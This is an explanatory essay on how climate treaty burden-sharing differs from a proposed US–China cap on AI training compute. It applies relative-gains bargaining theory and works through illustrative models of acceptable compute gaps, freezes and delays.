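# Sharing climate costs and capping AI compute: how the two bargains differ between the United States and China

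## What do climate treaties divide up, and what would an AI compute cap limit?

Climate treaties are agreements among states to reduce greenhouse gases, and much of the bargaining over them concerns who pays. An AI compute cap would be an agreement to limit the computing power, or "compute", used to train and run AI systems. Most of this compute comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Researchers have drafted several such agreements, some of them centred on the United States and China because most leading AI development happens there. The two countries have no compute cap in force between them.

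People who want a cap on AI compute often model it on climate agreements. In climate talks China, as a developing country, argues that the states that grew rich first should do more. Whether that argument applies to AI chips depends on what each kind of agreement divides up.

### The bill for a harm that every country suffers

Economists call greenhouse gas emissions an externality, a cost that falls on others and that the emitter does not pay. A power company pays for the coal it burns, but the carbon dioxide mixes into the atmosphere and warms every country. As an invented example, suppose that one tonne does $100 of damage worldwide, $15 of it in the country that emits it. A country acting in its own interest will spend up to $15 to avoid the tonne, although the world would benefit from avoiding it at any cost below $100. Every government faces a similar incentive, so all of them cut too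 little, and each would rather the others did the cutting. States negotiate over emissions because a cut is worth less to the country making it than to the world as a whole.

*The Kyoto Protocol*, a page from the UN climate treaty secretariat (UNFCCC), says of the effect on the atmosphere that "It does not matter where emissions are reduced." A tonne avoided at a Chinese steelworks helps Americans as much as a tonne avoided in Ohio, so countries are left to argue over who pays for the cuts.

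The treaties split that bill by the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), under which all states must act but richer and earlier polluters must do more. The principle goes back to the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* of 1992. Under Article 3.1, the parties should protect the climate "on the basis of equity" and according to their differing responsibilities and capabilities, and developed countries "should take the lead". The reason given in the preamble, in UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, is that the largest share of past and current emissions came from developed countries. CBDR therefore combines two separate ideas, that countries that caused more of the damage owe more and that richer countries can afford more. Article 3 also gives every party a right to promote sustainable development. The convention contained no national emission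 targets, but it asked industrialised countries to adopt policies and report on them.

Targets came with the Kyoto Protocol, which countries adopted in 1997 and which took effect in 2005. It applied CBDR in its strictest form, setting binding limits for 37 industrialised and ex-communist countries and the European Union but none for developing countries, including China. Together, the limits amounted to an average cut of 5% from 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, the only major emitter to do so according to Penn State's *Rationale of UNFCCC and the Kyoto Protocol*. A second round of targets covered 2013 to 2020, but countries ratified the amendment containing them so slowly that it took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

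Under the *Paris Agreement* of 2015, each country now writes its own pledge, called a "nationally determined contribution", and submits a new one every five years that should go further than the last. Countries are legally required to prepare a pledge and pursue measures towards it, but the target itself isn't binding. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* describes the remaining incentives to meet it as political pressure and the risk to a country's reputation. The agreement keeps CBDR but adds the qualification "in the light of different national circumstances". Article 4.4 applies this by saying that developed countries should keep leading with absolute cuts across their whole economies, while developing countries "are encouraged to move over time" towards such targets. Unlike Kyoto, which had two fixed lists of countries, Paris allows a country's exemption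 to end as it develops, though Article 4.4 doesn't say when.

### Where China and the United States stand now

China has kept the developing-country position throughout. The 1992 convention placed it outside Annex I, the list of countries with the heavier duties. Its share of world emissions has since risen from 9% in 1990 to 27% in 2024, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *China's 2035 climate pledge* (2025). Xinhua's *Chinese VP attends COP31 Antalya Leaders' Summit* (2026) reported that at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, Vice President Han Zheng again invoked CBDR and called on developed countries to lead in cutting emissions and to deliver the climate finance they had promised. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 12 November 2026* (2026) notes that China negotiates there in two blocs of developing countries: BASIC, with Brazil, South Africa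 and India, and the Like-Minded Developing Countries.

China's position has softened slightly. In September 2025 Xi Jinping pledged to bring emissions 7–10% below their peak by 2035, which Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025) identifies as China's first absolute target. In the same week China told the World Trade Organization that it would seek no new special treatment in trade negotiations, though it insisted that it was still a developing country, as Kanth (2025) reported in *Trade*. Climate Action Tracker, which grades national pledges, finds that China does not fit neatly into either the developed or the developing category. That seems right, and it matters for chips too, because a country with the world's second-largest AI industry has a weaker claim to late-developer treatment.

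The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, a year after giving the notice recorded in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). No other country has quit even once, according to Schonhardt's *So long, Paris* (2026). The United States remains a party to the 1992 convention until its withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). It sent no official delegation to COP31 in Antalya, but Volcovici's *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (2026) describes how governors and members of Congress went anyway and promised a return to Paris under a later president. Nearly 200 nations kept negotiating there without the historically largest emitter, whereas a compute cap between two powers could not continue if either one left.

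### Why compute is a candidate for limits

Regulators who worry about dangerous AI would ideally limit dangerous abilities, but abilities are hard to measure, and a test catches only the dangers that someone thought to test for. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) therefore argue for limiting compute, which anyone can count. Compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. Past models trained with more FLOP have tended to be more capable, but this pattern is not guaranteed to continue, and the compute needed for a given ability falls as algorithms improve.

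Compute also has practical advantages as something to limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes an earlier description of it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A big data centre is detectable because it needs megawatts of power and conspicuous cooling equipment. Compute is excludable because a supplier can decline to deliver a chip, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm.

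AI chips depend on very few suppliers, a bottleneck that carbon doesn't have. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need, the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore track most new AI chips from the time they are made. But none of the five companies has its headquarters in mainland China, so a cap would be easiest to enforce in places where Washington and its partners already have influence and Beijing has little.

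Finding chips that already exist is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can mostly pick out facilities with 10,000 or more H100s (an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick), which draw about 10 megawatts. The cooling equipment at a facility a tenth that size looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. Their analysis is purely technical and does not cover how the United States and China would check on each other.

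### Three caps that would treat the two countries differently

"Cap" can mean a limit on each training run, so that no one may use more than a set number of FLOP to train one model. It can mean a limit on national chip stocks, which restricts a country's total compute for all purposes. Or it can mean a freeze, which holds each country at its present level.

Suppose country A has ten million AI chips and country B has two million. If they agree on the same compute limit for each training run, both may train models up to the same size, though A can train more of them and serve more users. If they instead cap each country at ten million chips, A must stop adding chips and B may catch up. With a cap of two million, A must switch off four-fifths of its chips. A freeze on both countries' current totals keeps the ratio at five to one for as long as the agreement lasts. Each of these limits would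 slow AI development in some sense, but B could reasonably welcome one and reject another.

Most of the published numbers limit the compute used in a single training run. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which name a figure above which training would be illegal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), sets the lowest ceiling, at 10^24 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, both set the highest, at 10^27. The last column below shows how long 10,000 H100s would take to reach each ceiling, assuming each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second and runs at half that rate.

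| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above | Time to reach the ban on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | about 2 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none listed | about 3 weeks |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 6 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 6 years |

Scher and colleagues name two models from 2025 that lie just over the 10^24 limit, the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at roughly 5 × 10^24. Neither country could train a new model with that much compute or more, although existing models could stay in use.

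A 10^25 limit would allow both of those runs and forbid anything much more than twice as large. The European Union's AI Act begins to treat general-purpose models as a systemic risk at the same level, so one regulator already uses it to mark the upper end of the field. The limit is less firm than the table suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a ban, but Al Ramiah and colleagues, including Koopmanschap, give it as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

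The effect of a 10^27 cap today is much less certain. The cap is some 200 times the size of the gpt-oss-120B run, so it could affect only the very largest projects, and developers disclose little about how large those are. Scher and colleagues had confident estimates for only some models even in 2025. Miotti and colleagues also limit processing speed to 10^19 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would need more than three years to reach 10^27, so the speed limit would probably constrain developers first under their plan.

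Which country a compute cap limits depends on how high it is set. A cap far above China's current training runs but close to American ones would leave China room to grow while the United States waited. A cap below both countries' current runs would stop both, and would remove any advantage the United States gets from its larger clusters in training new models.

National ceilings on chip stocks are less developed. The closest provisions in the drafts are caps and quotas on chip production, which Koopmanschap and Barten find in two of the eight proposals, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and the other by Scher and colleagues. In practice, limiting training runs also leads towards controlling stocks, because a developer can split one forbidden run into many permitted ones, and inspectors have little time to notice a cluster that needs only two days to reach the limit. Scher and colleagues would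 therefore require any group of more than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored facility.

Any fixed limit also becomes outdated, because a run of 10^24 FLOP produces a better model each year as algorithms improve. The drafts therefore allow the limit to be revised. Under the Scher plan, an executive council whose first members are the United States and China would have that power. Scher and coauthors wrote in late 2025 that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

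### The climate analogy and the claim against it

The argument for treating AI like climate change is first that both cause harms that cross borders, with no central authority to stop them. Harvard International Review adds a further similarity, quoting the United Nations, that in both cases the costs of acting "do not fall evenly" and poorer countries need help to meet them. On this view, climate treaties show that rivals can reach a broad agreement when the problem is serious enough, and they provide institutions tested over thirty years, including scientific panels and regular conferences.

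A stronger version of the analogy rests on what a dangerous training run could do. Scher and colleagues want a halt mainly because they think superintelligent AI could escape human control and kill everyone, whichever country built it. If they are right, a developer racing to build such a system is like the coal-burning power company, collecting the profit while the whole world carries the risk. Scholefield and colleagues make a milder argument, warning that competition between states could lead all of them to neglect safety. If either argument is right, AI development has an externality, and the analogy is more than a loose comparison.

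The analogy between climate treaties and a compute cap is strained by what each one limits. A power company has no use for carbon dioxide. It wants to sell electricity, and it loses nothing by giving up coal if solar panels deliver the same electricity at the same price. Climate diplomacy encourages such substitutes, and Han Zheng used part of his speech in Antalya to ask for the free flow of green technology. An AI developer wants the compute itself, for what it can do. The obvious substitute is a better algorithm that gets the same ability from fewer chips, but that would bring back the danger the cap was meant to remove. Scher and colleagues therefore restrict research on such algorithms as well, so that their agreement would hold back the capability however a country might reach it.

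Capability is also what the two countries are competing over. Scher and colleagues list ceding "the U.S. technological lead in AI" among the drawbacks of their own plan. A Harvard International Review article, though sympathetic to the analogy, reports American fears that regulation would give Chinese firms a "leg up". It also expresses doubt that either government is as willing to restrain itself on AI as on climate.

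Climate treaties share out a cost, while a compute cap would ration an advantage. The claim tested here is that arguments about fairness should therefore matter less to China's position on AI than arguments about power. That does not necessarily follow, because an advantage can also be shared unfairly. The same Harvard article reports a worry that limits on AI would keep less-developed countries from catching up with larger economies.

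There are two competing explanations of China's stance. On the equity reading, China is claiming a developing country's right to fair room to grow. It argues that it started late, that others built up their computing power first, and that it should not be held at its current level. This argument applies the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) to chips. On the relative-power reading, China is concerned with its security and its position against the United States, and it judges a cap by relative gains, or what it gains compared with its rival. A government can hold both views at once, or use the language of one to advance the other.

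China's response to a freeze would not show whether the equity reading or the relative-power reading is right, since a late developer and a trailing rival would both refuse it. Its response to the halt at 10^24 FLOP would reveal more. The halt applies one limit to unequal countries, which developing countries avoided at Kyoto, so on the equity reading China should object unless it gets something in return. On the relative-power reading, the halt would appeal to China because only the United States would give up a lead, though Beijing would have to weigh that against letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

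## Why is sharing a cost a different bargain from limiting an advantage?

The relative-power reading rests on the claim that a state may reject a deal that benefits it because the deal benefits a rival more. Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about when states do this. Much depends on whether the rival could use its gains against the other side, and a saving on climate policy differs greatly from a stock of AI chips in that respect.

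### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, argued from the realist position that states have no government above them to protect them. A partner may later become an enemy, so each state has to watch how much stronger an agreement makes the other. Grieco expressed this in a formula, which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, examines critically:

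U = V − k(W − V)

Here U is what an agreement is worth to a state, V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between the two gains. A state with k = 0 considers only its own gain, while one with k = 1 subtracts the whole gap from it. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies.

Grieco also wrote that a state will refuse or leave an arrangement if its partners gain relatively more, even when its own gains are large. Lieshout points out that Grieco's formula doesn't imply this. Suppose a state gains 25 from a deal and its partner gains 60. With k at 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts, although its partner gets more than twice as much. If k were 0.72, it would refuse. The formula seems more useful than this claim, because it leaves open how much relative gains matter.

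Lieshout also objects that Grieco neglects what happens without a deal. A state facing destruction by an enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it, because the alternative is worse. This matters for AI because the alternative to an agreement is a race, and the two sides have different expectations of how it would go.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the disagreement over relative gains to the constraints states face, while most earlier writers had traced it to different assumptions about what states want. Those constraints could explain why k is high in one negotiation and low in another. Cooperation breaks down if a state can use its gains to fight its partner without heavy losses. The same two states can cooperate for their absolute gains if the losses from fighting would be too great.

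Grieco's formula fits this view if each unit of the gap would let the better-off state extract k units from the other later. Even a state that cared only about its own welfare would then value the deal at V − k(W − V).

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that relative gains can block a deal that would benefit both sides only if the states can't credibly promise not to use the gains to extort more later and can't divide the gains in a way that preserves their present bargaining power. Fearon doubts Grieco's evidence, which came from trade talks between the United States and the European Community, because both sides bargained hard but showed little sign of fearing coercion. A government that wants a larger share for its high-technology firms is simply bargaining. Likewise, China's wish for more chips doesn't by itself show concern for relative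 gains. That would require evidence that Chinese leaders worry about what the United States could do to them with its lead.

The number of states also matters. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but finds that the effect weakens with more than two. With only two states, one's relative loss is the other's relative gain, whereas in a larger group a state may fall behind one partner and still move ahead of the others. Grieco replied in Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. Their dispute is much more relevant to climate talks, which have nearly 200 parties, than to a compute cap between two leading powers, where both expect relative gains to matter.

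### Climate: moving a cost from one country to another

*Cooperation in the Unbalanced Commons* (Parson and Zeckhauser, 1995) treats the climate treaty as providing a collective good, "from which all benefit but which states provide individually". The following example and its numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose the United States and China both cut emissions. If they split the cost evenly, each ends up 1 unit better off than if neither had acted. They then move an amount t of the cost from China to the United States, as CBDR would suggest. The United States now gains 1 − t. China, spared that cost, gains 1 + t. The gap between them is 2t, so by Grieco's formula the deal is worth this much to the United States:

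U = (1 − t) − k × 2t = 1 − (1 + 2k)t

The United States accepts as long as U is not negative, which means t can be at most 1/(1 + 2k). With k = 0 the limit is 1, so the United States would give up its entire gain before refusing. The limit falls to one half with k = 0.5 and to one third with k = 1. When k = 1 and t is one third, the United States gains two thirds of a unit and China gains four thirds.

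Concern about China therefore makes the United States less generous, but it never rules out a deal. However large k becomes, an even split creates no gap and remains acceptable to both countries. They usually have a range of acceptable splits and must settle on one, with China wanting a high t and the United States a low one. Fearon notes, following the economist Thomas Schelling, that a principle both sides recognise can be decisive in such a dispute. CBDR is such a principle, and past responsibility and need both favour a high t.

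More countries would widen the range. Suppose the United States compares itself with the average of all the others, and each of them except China gains 1. With k = 1, the limit on t rises from 1/3 with China alone to 0.4 with one more country, and approaches 1/2 as the number grows. This averaging is an invented simplification, not Snidal's own model, but its result points in the same direction. It also ignores that each additional country has the same incentive to let others do the cutting.

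### Compute: dividing a source of power

States often bargain over things that would make one of them stronger. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the example of Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Giving up the islands might have been better for Finland than war if Stalin had made no further demands, but he had no way to guarantee that he wouldn't.

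Limiting compute is more like the islands example than like splitting a bill, although a limit could also protect both sides. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue that the United States and China share an interest in surviving advanced AI, but that their interests diverge over relative gains and the distribution of power.

Let g be the leader's share of the two countries' combined compute minus the follower's share. If the United States has 70% and China 30%, g is 0.4, and if they are level, g is 0. Suppose a gap of g is worth +gS to the United States and −gS to China, where S measures how much is at stake in the rivalry. Suppose also a cap gives each country a benefit D by reducing a danger that both face. Experts disagree widely about the size of that danger, so D can take any value here.

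There is no need for a separate term for relative gains, such as Grieco's k, because S already includes what a country loses when its rival pulls ahead. Even a government concerned only with its own security would therefore care about the gap.

If both countries expect a gap of e without a deal, the United States compares gS + D with eS. It accepts any g of at least e − D/S. China compares −gS + D with −eS and accepts any g up to e + D/S. Both therefore accept any gap between these two limits:

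e − D/S ≤ g ≤ e + D/S

When the two countries agree about the future, they can always make a deal. Setting g equal to e leaves their relative power as it would have been otherwise and gives each of them D. Because this division preserves bargaining power, like those Fearon describes, relative gains no longer prevent a deal.

The difficulty begins when the United States and China expect different gaps. Suppose the United States expects to keep a gap of 0.4, while China expects to catch up completely, which would make the gap 0. The United States then accepts any gap of at least 0.4 − D/S, and China accepts any gap up to D/S.

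| D/S | Gaps the United States accepts | Gaps China accepts | Gaps both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 or more | 0.1 or less | none |
| 0.2 | 0.2 or more | 0.2 or less | 0.2 only |
| 0.3 | 0.1 or more | 0.3 or less | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0 or more | 0.4 or less | 0 to 0.4 |

No cap is possible unless D/S is at least 0.2, because the shared danger must be large enough, relative to the stakes of the rivalry, to offset both sides' optimism. If both were pessimistic instead, with the United States expecting a gap of 0 and China expecting a gap of 0.4, they could agree even if D were zero.

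The two forecasts in the table can't both be right, and Fearon's 1995 article explains why rivals often fail to settle such disagreements by comparing their evidence. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty, so the two estimates of victory added up to more than 100%. Japan had better intelligence about the Russian forces and knew more about its own army, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have weakened its war plan by explaining it. An AI developer has a similar problem, because proving that it has a better algorithm could mean revealing it.

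Chips are easier to divide than islands, which helps negotiators. Fearon finds that bargaining over a source of power leads to war only under restrictive conditions, in which even the smallest possible transfer causes a large jump in one side's military chances. Negotiators can adjust a compute gap one data centre at a time, so they can probably avoid such jumps. The exception would be a race in which a slight lead decided the outcome, for example because the first country to build a superintelligent system could stop the other from building one. A small change in g would then be worth nearly all of S, and the straight-line values in the example would no longer hold.

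The limits on g depend on what each government expects from the race and on how it weighs the shared danger against the rivalry, not on need or past responsibility. A gap of 0.3 would let the United States do the same things even if American firms hadn't built their data centres first. A principle of fairness could still help the two governments choose a gap between 0.1 and 0.3, much as CBDR helps to choose t. But even with such a principle, China would not accept a gap of 0.4 when D/S is 0.3, and there would be no deal if no gap suited both sides.

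This result depends partly on the assumption that any change in the gap helps one country exactly as much as it hurts the other. If countries used compute mainly for economic growth, an extra chip might help a poorer country more than losing it would hurt a richer one. The compute bargain would then be more like the climate bargain, and each country's need would matter. Equity therefore matters more to a cap when more of the value of compute comes from ordinary use and less from rivalry.

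### Why a freeze costs the follower more

A freeze sets g at its present level, say 0.4. As before, the United States expects a gap of 0.4 without a deal, while China expects to close the gap. Both countries would accept the same duty and receive D, but the United States would give up nothing and China, the follower, would give up 0.4S. The United States would therefore sign for any benefit at all, while China would sign only if D were at least 0.4S. If D/S is 0.3, China refuses the freeze, even though both countries would accept a cap that narrowed the gap to between 0.1 and 0.3.

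China loses from a freeze because it expects to catch up. If both countries instead expected the gap to widen to 0.6, China would still be behind, but it would gain 0.2S from a freeze at 0.4, and the United States would lose the same amount. The United States would then object unless D/S were at least 0.2.

The Eisenhower administration was in roughly this position in the 1950s. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote in a June 1955 memo that the Soviet bloc's economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". Fearon's 1998 article quotes the memo as a clear case of a government holding out because it expects its rival to give in first. Dulles thought the arms race was costly, but also that the United States was winning it and that its greater military potential gave it bargaining power it should not trade away for little in return.

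A follower that refuses a freeze may therefore be confident about its prospects, and one that proposes a freeze may be doubtful. Neither signal is fully reliable, because a government that privately expects to fall behind can still refuse a first offer in the hope of a better one.

There is also a reason why a follower that expects to catch up might accept a limit. Fearon's 1995 article considers two states, one of which will soon become stronger. The rising state cannot credibly promise that it won't use its new strength to demand more, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance. In Fearon's model this happens when:

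δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose, as an invented example, that a rising state's chance of winning a war will go from 50% now to 60% later, and that both states value next year 90% as much as this year. A prize worth 1 unit a year is then worth 10 units in total over all future years. The declining state does better by attacking now if war would cost it less than 4 units. A modest shift in power can therefore cause a war, even though both states know the odds and neither wants to fight for its own sake.

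The rising state can sometimes prevent this by limiting its own growth. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any one state develops it. If China believed that catching up would provoke an American attack on its data centres, avoiding the attack would be part of D, and a cap that left China somewhat behind could still be worth signing. Likewise, if the United States were about to pull far ahead, China would be the declining state and would find an American promise of restraint hard to believe.

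### Holding out for better terms

The table shows when a cap is possible, but it doesn't show how soon the two countries would agree on one. With D/S at 0.3, the United States would push for a gap of 0.3 and China for 0.1. Fearon's 1998 article describes all international cooperation as a bargain over terms followed by a problem of enforcement. In the model, two states choose between two possible deals, one better for each of them, and both pay a cost for every year without agreement. If neither gives way at once, the average delay is:

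(x − y) / r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]

Here x − y is the yearly difference between a state's better and worse deal, c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly costs without an agreement, and r is the rate at which the states discount the future. In Fearon's example, the difference is 1, each state's cost is 5 and the discount rate is 10%, so the average delay is one year. Halving the discount rate to 5% doubles the average delay to two years.

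Fearon argues that when states care more about the future, agreements are easier to enforce, because the threat of later retaliation discourages cheating. But states also bargain harder, because good terms are worth more to them and waiting is less painful. A compute freeze intended to last for decades would therefore give each country a strong reason to hold out for better terms. Under the Paris Agreement's five-year cycle, a government that dislikes its share can hope to change it fairly soon. Regular reviews might make a compute cap easier to sign for the same reason.

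Fearon's model probably understates the problem for AI. In the model, delay hurts both states but doesn't change the strength of either. In an AI race, the gap between the countries changes during negotiations, so a country that expects to gain ground has an additional reason to wait.

### What the examples leave out

The two constructed examples assume that everyone keeps their promises. In Fearon's model, an agreement is easier to enforce when the parties can detect violations quickly and cheating brings little immediate profit. If a country secretly burns more coal, it saves some money and the others can respond the following year. But secretly training a much more powerful AI system might make a country strong enough that any response would be useless. Fearon notes that threats of retaliation can fail when a move now changes later bargaining power. A D/S of 0.2 is only a minimum for the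 pair of forecasts in the table, because in practice the shared danger would also have to outweigh the risk of being cheated.

Side payments could help to a limited extent. Suppose D/S is 0.3 and the United States offers China market access or some other benefit worth 0.1S to China, at the same cost to itself. China now accepts a gap of up to 0.4, and the United States needs a gap of at least 0.2. The payment makes the freeze acceptable by shifting the range of acceptable gaps, but it doesn't widen that range. If D/S were below 0.2, a payment could produce a deal only if it were worth more to China than it cost the United States. Relief from a trade barrier that hurt both countries might meet that condition.

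Other countries would affect both bargains. In talks among many states, a government that holds out too long risks the others reaching an agreement without it. Fearon cites the negotiations over the Single European Act, in which France and Germany raised the prospect of their own free trade area when talks with Britain stalled. This threat works less well against a state the deal requires, and a cap on leading AI development requires both the United States and China. Third countries might also catch up while the two leaders were held back by a cap, which would give Washington and Beijing a common reason either to include them or to refuse a cap.

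Treating each country as a single decision-maker hides domestic politics. A chip company, a finance ministry and an army would value S differently, and a leader who needs the support of all three may find it hard to make any new offer. The reasons officials give in public can also mislead. When the United States negotiated missile limits with the Soviet Union in the early 1970s, American military officers complained that compliance would be hard to monitor. Fearon judges that this complaint was often an acceptable way to object to the terms themselves.

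Neither example includes fairness as a motive. A government might reject an unequal deal because it finds the inequality insulting, even if the other side could never use its gains as a weapon. *Cooperation under comparison* (Stark and Kosiorowski, 2026) models cooperation among individuals who dislike having less than others. Grieco's formula would describe such people reasonably well when they had less, with k representing resentment instead of fear.

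Concern about relative gains can be told apart from a desire for fairness when a state comes out ahead. In Grieco's formula, a gap in a state's favour increases its satisfaction, whereas a state that wanted only fair treatment would have no reason to seek more than its fair share. Either motive could explain a Chinese request for equal compute, but fairness to late developers would be a poor explanation for a request for a lasting lead over the United States.

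## Has climate bargaining been free of rivalry?

American politicians have objected for almost thirty years that climate treaties would give China and other competitors an economic advantage, so climate bargaining has always involved rivalry as well as cost sharing. How much this weakens the contrast with AI depends on which advantage these politicians feared losing and whether that fear determined what the United States did.

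### The American objection from Kyoto to Antalya

In July 1997, about five months before the Kyoto conference, the U.S. Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. *S. Res. 98* (1997) opposed signing any treaty that set new emissions limits for rich countries unless developing countries took on "new specific scheduled commitments" in the same period. It also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, and its preamble lists "trade disadvantages" among the possible harms. The resolution wasn't binding, but ratifying a treaty requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

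The senators argued that a treaty binding only rich countries would cost the United States money and hardly benefit the climate. Energy would become more expensive in Ohio than in China or Mexico, so an Ohio steelmaker would lose customers or move its plant abroad, and a foreign plant would emit the carbon dioxide instead. According to the Congressional Record (1997), Byrd warned that exempt countries would "siphon off American industries". Hagel quoted a draft study for the Department of Energy, which predicted that controls on six heavy industries would mainly shift output, jobs and emissions to countries outside the treaty.

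Byrd accepted that fair limits should depend on a country's level of development, and told the Senate that the purpose was not "to choke off" Mexico's or China's growth. In his view, China could begin with modest commitments as long as they were binding from the start. John Kerry of Massachusetts, who also backed the resolution, would have given poorer countries several extra years to reach their goals. Both men could accept a mild form of CBDR, but they rejected the complete exemption that Kyoto later gave.

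George W. Bush used the same two arguments in March 2001. He opposed Kyoto because it "exempts 80 percent of the world", including China and India, and because it would damage the economy (White House, *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig*, 2001). In other remarks that year, he accepted that the United States had a responsibility to cut emissions but complained that China, then the second-largest emitter, was "entirely exempted" (Bush, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 2001).

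The Paris Agreement ended that exemption, since China now wrote a pledge like everyone else, but the objection persisted. When Donald Trump announced the first American withdrawal in 2017, he said that foreign lobbyists wanted the United States to stay in "to give their country an economic edge over the United States". He also complained, according to the White House transcript, that China could build hundreds of coal plants and "we can't". The agreement contains no such rule, and Trump called it "non-binding" in the same speech. The unequal treatment came from the pledges that the United States and China had each chosen to make.

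Trump's second administration has given several reasons for staying out of climate agreements. The January 2025 order to leave the Paris Agreement, the White House's *Putting America First in International Environmental Agreements*, requires that such agreements not "unduly or unfairly burden the United States". That September, Trump told the United Nations that green policies mainly "redistribute manufacturing and industrial activity" to polluting countries, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump calls carbon footprint a 'hoax' in UN address criticizing green policies*. The White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* rejects "Net Zero" as an ideology that helps to "subsidize our adversaries". In January 2026, the White House memorandum *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* extended the withdrawal to the 1992 climate convention.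 The accompanying fact sheet, quoted in Scientific American, cites conflict with "U.S. sovereignty and economic strength".

The White House's newest explanation for staying out of climate talks doesn't mention China. Asked about the American absence from the Antalya summit in November 2026, spokesperson Taylor Rogers talked about common sense and cheap, reliable energy, according to CFi.CN's *美国继续缺席全球气候谈判* (2026).

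### Lost factories or lost power?

Most of the rivals that American senators named in 1997 were no military threat. The resolution listed Mexico, Brazil and South Korea, an American ally, alongside China and India. Kerry's sharpest complaint was about the European Union's plan to meet its target jointly, which would have let Portugal raise its emissions by 40% and Greece by 30% while other members cut theirs. He objected because American firms would have no similar right to trade emissions with other countries, and called the plan "anti-United States".

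Fearon's point that countries can bargain hard over trade without fearing coercion also applies to climate talks. If a steelworks in Ohio closes, the United States suffers an absolute loss whether the replacement opens in China or in Mexico. Trump's phrase "economic edge" comes closer to a complaint about relative gains, and the 2025 strategy comes closest, because "adversaries" are countries whose strength is itself a danger. The security version of the objection is prominent only in the recent record.

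*Patterns of International Cooperation and the Explanatory Power of Relative Gains* (Grundig, 2006) examines relative gains in climate policy more systematically, by comparing cooperation on climate change, ozone depletion and trade. A country that stays out of a trade agreement misses the lower tariffs and falls behind the members, but one that stays out of a climate agreement enjoys the same climate as the members and saves the cost, so it moves ahead of them. Ozone falls in between, because a country outside the Montreal Protocol of 1987 still benefits from the ozone layer but faces restrictions on trading the banned chemicals with members. States that care about relative gains should therefore cooperate most readily on trade and least readily on climate.

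This test cannot distinguish rivalry from plain free-riding, which predicts the same order. A state that cared nothing about its rivals would also prefer to let others pay for a stable climate and would join a trade agreement to get the lower tariffs. Vezirgiannidou (2008), in *The Kyoto Agreement and the Pursuit of Relative Gains*, applied the relative-gains argument to Kyoto itself. Studying a single negotiation provides evidence of what the participants said they feared, which a comparison of outcomes does not. In the Senate debate, that was mostly the loss of jobs and industries.

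In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) used quantitative data, archives and interviews with policymakers, and found only weak evidence that governments hold back on climate policy because others might free-ride. Governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries were doing, with or without a treaty to restrain free-riders. They argue that the conflict is mainly inside countries, between groups that would gain from climate policy and groups that would lose, such as coal companies and their workers. This challenges both the usual economic account of climate treaties and the relative-gains account.

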